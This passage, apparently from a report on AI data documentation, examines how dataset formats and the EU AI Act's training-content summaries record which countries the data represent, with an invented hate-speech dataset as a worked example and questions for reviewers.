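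Collecting no data also has a downside for users. *Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025) surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria, and 52% of those whose responses could be classified reported problems with language or cultural fit. Among people who found the AI's answers unreliable or irrelevant to where they live, 91.5% said they checked them, compared with 80.8% of the others. The survey included only people who use AI, so it missed anyone who had given up on it because it worked badly.

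## Documenting which countries the data represent

A team that has counted, filtered, reweighted and extended its data knows far more about it than anyone who later downloads it, and can share that knowledge through documentation. If a dataset's page states that 2% of the posts come from Kenya and that no Kenyans labeled them, a company in Nairobi can look for other data or plan its own labeling before it trains a model. Without that information, the company may discover the gap from its users' complaints.

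Documentation reduces errors only if someone reads it and then chooses other data, corrects the data or doesn't use the model in a country where it works badly. A classifier trained on the same posts makes the same mistakes, however well its makers described the posts.

A description of the countries in a dataset is also useful when the data can't be obtained. Tonneau and colleagues couldn't obtain half of the Indonesian hate speech datasets they identified, or 38% of the Portuguese ones. A table of countries in the papers about those datasets would still let readers see which countries the data represent.

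### What the common formats cover

Bender and Friedman (2018), in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, proposed a short text to accompany every language dataset. In it, the dataset's makers describe the age, gender, ethnicity, native language and socioeconomic status of both the speakers and the annotators. They also state when and where people wrote or spoke, and which variety of the language they used. The makers can identify the variety with a standard tag that includes a region, such as en-NG for English in Nigeria.

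*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2021) lists questions for a dataset's makers to answer, from its purpose to its maintenance. If the dataset is a sample from a larger collection, they explain whether the sample is representative, for example in geographic coverage, and how they checked. They also describe any subgroups the dataset identifies and state who collected the data.

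*Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022), from Google, arranges similar information in blocks, from a brief overview to full detail. Its template has space for annotators' languages and locations.

None of the three requires the number of samples from each country, so dataset makers can complete any of them without reporting it. Nwatu and colleagues found that fewer than one in five dataset records explicitly named a country.

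MLCommons, an industry group, developed Croissant, a format for dataset descriptions that software can read. The *Croissant Format Specification* presents it as a common vocabulary for describing datasets so that different tools can load them. Dublin Core, a metadata organization, lists Croissant's main layers as general information, files, and the structure of the records. An extension for responsible AI covers where the data came from and how people labeled it.

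Croissant can record geography but is poorly suited to recording each country's share of a dataset. It builds on schema.org, a shared set of web labels, which includes a "spatialCoverage" property for the places a work is about. The property can name Nigeria but cannot record that Nigeria supplies 7% of the samples. GeoCroissant, an extension for satellite images and maps, uses the same property for bounding boxes, according to ZOO-Project's *GeoCroissant Metadata Standard*. A box around Nigeria also contains parts of Benin, Niger and Cameroon.

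A better option is to add a country column to the data and describe it in Croissant like any other column. Anyone can then count the samples from each country, even after removing some samples.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, even an open-source one, to publish a summary of the model's training content. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary must use the template in the Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

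The obligation has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the obligation since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

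Four parts of the template concern language or place:

- **Languages:** developers describe the languages in the training data, especially official EU languages.
- **National or regional characteristics:** developers describe these only where the information is "readily available", relevant and practicable to give.
- **Crawled content:** developers describe what they collected from the web, including its geographical characteristics. This doesn't cover ready-made public collections such as Common Crawl.
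- **Websites:** developers list the top 10% of the domains they crawled, by amount of content. Small companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

The list of domains could be the most useful part, because outsiders could count its country-code endings to roughly estimate each country's share. But the template doesn't require the exact mix of sources, and developers give the amount of text only as one of three very broad ranges. The template also has no field for where annotators live.

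The Commission says the summary is meant partly to help companies that build on a model assess the diversity of its data and protect cultural diversity. The fields seem too loose for that, because a developer can complete all of them without giving a number for any country.

Three summaries show how developers answer: OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), covering the Gemini 3 Pro family, and the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), covering Apertus 1.5.

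| Model | Languages | Countries or regions | Websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Strong English coverage, with substantial text in EU and other languages | Aims for broad geographic coverage | Types of site only, such as "region-specific portals" |
| Gemini 3 Pro family | Many languages, "representative of the internet in general" | No information | Types of site only, such as government and research |
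| Apertus 1.5 | More than 1,000 languages, in proportion to their web text | No shares, though it names some national sources, such as Swiss case law | No list of domains, but links to the large public datasets |

A company in Ghana can't tell from any of these descriptions how much Ghanaian text a model learned from. "Strong English coverage" could mean mostly American text, and a data mix that follows the internet probably has the internet's imbalances. Apertus is still much easier to audit, because anyone can download its main datasets and count the text from each country, but everyone who wants those counts has to repeat work that the developers could have done once.

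The same template allows more detail. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the summary for Bielik, a Polish model. Its makers used an optional field to explain that the data came from Polish and EU legal and administrative sources and included Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian. But Bielik is a modified version of a Mistral model, and developers who modify a model only have to describe the data they added, so a reader has to find a second summary for the rest.

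Blankvoort and colleagues also graded summaries on 242 points, such as whether information is complete and easy to find. Readers can learn little about country representation from these grades. Bielik scored 71% for usefulness, while the image model Bria 3.2 scored 95%, partly because it used only licensed data, for which the template requires little detail. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running list of grades, gives Apertus 1.5 an A+ for usefulness, although its summary doesn't list any country's share of the data.

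### A filled-in example

The tables below document an invented dataset of English social media posts for a hate speech classifier. The first table shows whose countries the dataset's makers recorded and how they recorded them.

| Item | Entry | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Authors' countries | UK, India, Nigeria and others; 20% unknown | The platform's location label for 5,600 posts, profile text for 2,400 |
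| Accuracy of authors' countries | 188 of 200 correct (94%, interval 90–97%) | The makers read the authors' other posts |
| Countries the posts discuss | Not recorded | – |
| Annotators' countries | UK 6, India 4, Nigeria 2 | Questionnaire |
| Labels for Nigerian posts | Two Nigerian annotators and one British annotator per post | Labeling records |
| Makers' countries | A British university and an Indian company | Employers' addresses |

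The next table has the number of posts before and after filtering. The representation ratios are for the filtered posts and leave out those of unknown origin.

| Author's country | Expected users (γ) | Before filtering | After filtering | Representation ratio | Weight in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 40% | 9,000 (45%) | 5,000 (50%) | 1.56 | 0.70 |
| India | 40% | 4,000 (20%) | 1,800 (18%) | 0.56 | 1.39 |
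| Nigeria | 15% | 2,000 (10%) | 700 (7%) | 0.58 | 2.14 |
| Other known countries | 5% | 1,000 (5%) | 500 (5%) | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| Unknown | – | 4,000 (20%) | 2,000 (20%) | – | 1.00 |

A reader can learn things from this that the makers may have missed. The filters kept 56% of British posts but only 35% of Nigerian ones, perhaps because a language identifier rejected posts that mix English with Pidgin. A looser filter is probably the first thing to try, since it could recover some of the 1,300 lost Nigerian posts.

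India is underrepresented wherever the posts with no known country come from, because its share can't exceed 38% (assuming the known countries are right). Nigeria's share could be anywhere from 7% to 27%, so the table doesn't show whether it is underrepresented.

The weights raise Nigeria's share of the training loss from 7% to 15% and India's from 18% to 25%. They modestly reduce the effective sample size, from 10,000 to about 8,600.

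For the last table, the developers tested the classifier with and without weights on the same 2,000 posts per country, chosen at random from posts that users had reported. Three local people who hadn't worked on the training data labeled each post. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Country | Hateful posts | Recall without weights | Recall with weights | False positive rate without weights | False positive rate with weights |
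|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 200 | 83% (77–88) | 82% (76–87) | 4.0% (3.2–5.0) | 3.9% (3.1–4.9) |
| India | 240 | 70% (64–75) | 75% (69–80) | 5.0% (4.1–6.1) | 5.5% (4.5–6.7) |
| Nigeria | 150 | 54% (46–62) | 66% (58–73) | 6.0% (5.0–7.2) | 8.0% (6.8–9.3) |

Both versions classified the same posts, so the makers can compare them post by post. This comparison can show that the improvement is unlikely to be chance, even though the two intervals for Nigerian recall overlap. Suppose the weighted version caught 22 hateful posts that the other missed, and missed 4 that the other caught. If the two versions were equally good, a split this uneven would occur only about once in 2,000 tests.

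The weighted version caught 18 more hateful Nigerian posts but also flagged 37 more harmless ones. Whether that is better overall depends on what happens to flagged posts. If a team published only the recall figures, readers couldn't judge this, because recall doesn't count harmless posts that were flagged.

### Objections to country tables

As Tonneau and colleagues note, makers usually leave coordinates and profile locations out of public datasets to protect the authors' privacy. Country totals reveal much less, and publishing them would have spared the researchers from looking up tweets one by one. Totals can still put very small groups at risk, so if a dataset has three authors from Bhutan, the makers can list Bhutan by name but put its count under "other countries". Annotators need more care because there are often only a few. When a dataset has one annotator from each of four ethnic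 groups, as NAIJAHATE does, a detailed description could identify each person to their colleagues.

A country's share of 8.75% looks exact even when the dataset's makers guessed many of the countries from profile text. In the example, Nigeria accounts for 8.75% of the posts with a known country, but its share of the whole dataset could be up to three times as high. Makers can avoid this false precision by publishing rounded percentages along with the share of posts whose country is unknown, the method used to assign countries, and the result of a manual check. This is better than leaving the table out, which wouldn't make anyone's knowledge of the data more accurate.

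Recording countries during collection takes little work, but reconstructing them years later can be difficult or impossible. The Commission lets developers of models from before August 2025 leave out information that is too hard to retrieve if they explain why. A small team without the resources to produce all the tables above could still publish the known countries, the share of data whose country is unknown, and its method in a few lines.

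The objection with the most evidence behind it is that developers fill in documentation forms without effect. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) accuses most developers of ticking boxes, and reports that none had named the specific websites they crawled. Blankvoort and colleagues cite a document for Microsoft's Phi-4 that answers a question about training data by stating that Microsoft follows the law. They recommend more structured questions. Numbers would also help, because anyone with access to the data can check a country's share against a sample, while a claim of "broad geographic coverage" is almost impossible to disprove.

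### Does documentation change what people do?

The best direct evidence that documentation helps people notice problems in data is a small experiment. Boyd (2021), in *Datasheets for Datasets help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data*, gave 23 engineers a dataset with deliberate ethical problems and asked them to think aloud while using it. The 11 who also had a datasheet mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often. This doesn't show that they would fix such problems at work, under a deadline.

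In *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) studied model cards, which describe models rather than datasets. Only 44.2% of the Hugging Face models they examined had one. When they added detailed cards to 42 popular models, downloads tended to rise. This increase gives developers a reason to write documentation, but it doesn't show that people chose models better suited to their country.

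The EU rule has changed what developers publish. In late 2025, OpenAI, Google and Mistral offered only very brief descriptions of their training data, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*. In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues found four summaries, plus the Phi-4 document. The AI Accountability Lab had found 39 by 7 August and later 80, although it believes that another 46 models still lack one. Some of the increase comes from new models and longer searching, but some developers probably also published because enforcement was approaching. One Google model had been on the EU market since November 2025, but the first version of its summary is dated 2 July 2026, a month before enforcement began.

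None of this evidence shows that documentation has narrowed a gap between countries. It would most plausibly do so if buyers, reviewers or regulators asked for the numbers and refused data or models without them.

### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer who has to judge whether a correction worked can ask the team:

1. Whose country did you count (authors, subjects, annotators or makers), and what share is unknown?
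2. Which fairness aim and reference population did you choose, and did you choose them before seeing the results?
3. Did local people label the test samples, and did you keep those samples out of training?
4. Did you test the old and new versions on the same samples, and is the change larger than chance would produce?
5. Does the improvement hold up when you train again with a different random seed?
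6. Did the worst-country error fall, or did the gap narrow because another country got worse?
7. Which kinds of error rose in the country you were trying to help?
8. Would the same amount of extra data from elsewhere have helped as much?
9. Do the documented shares and test results describe the version that people use now, after all later filtering and post-training?
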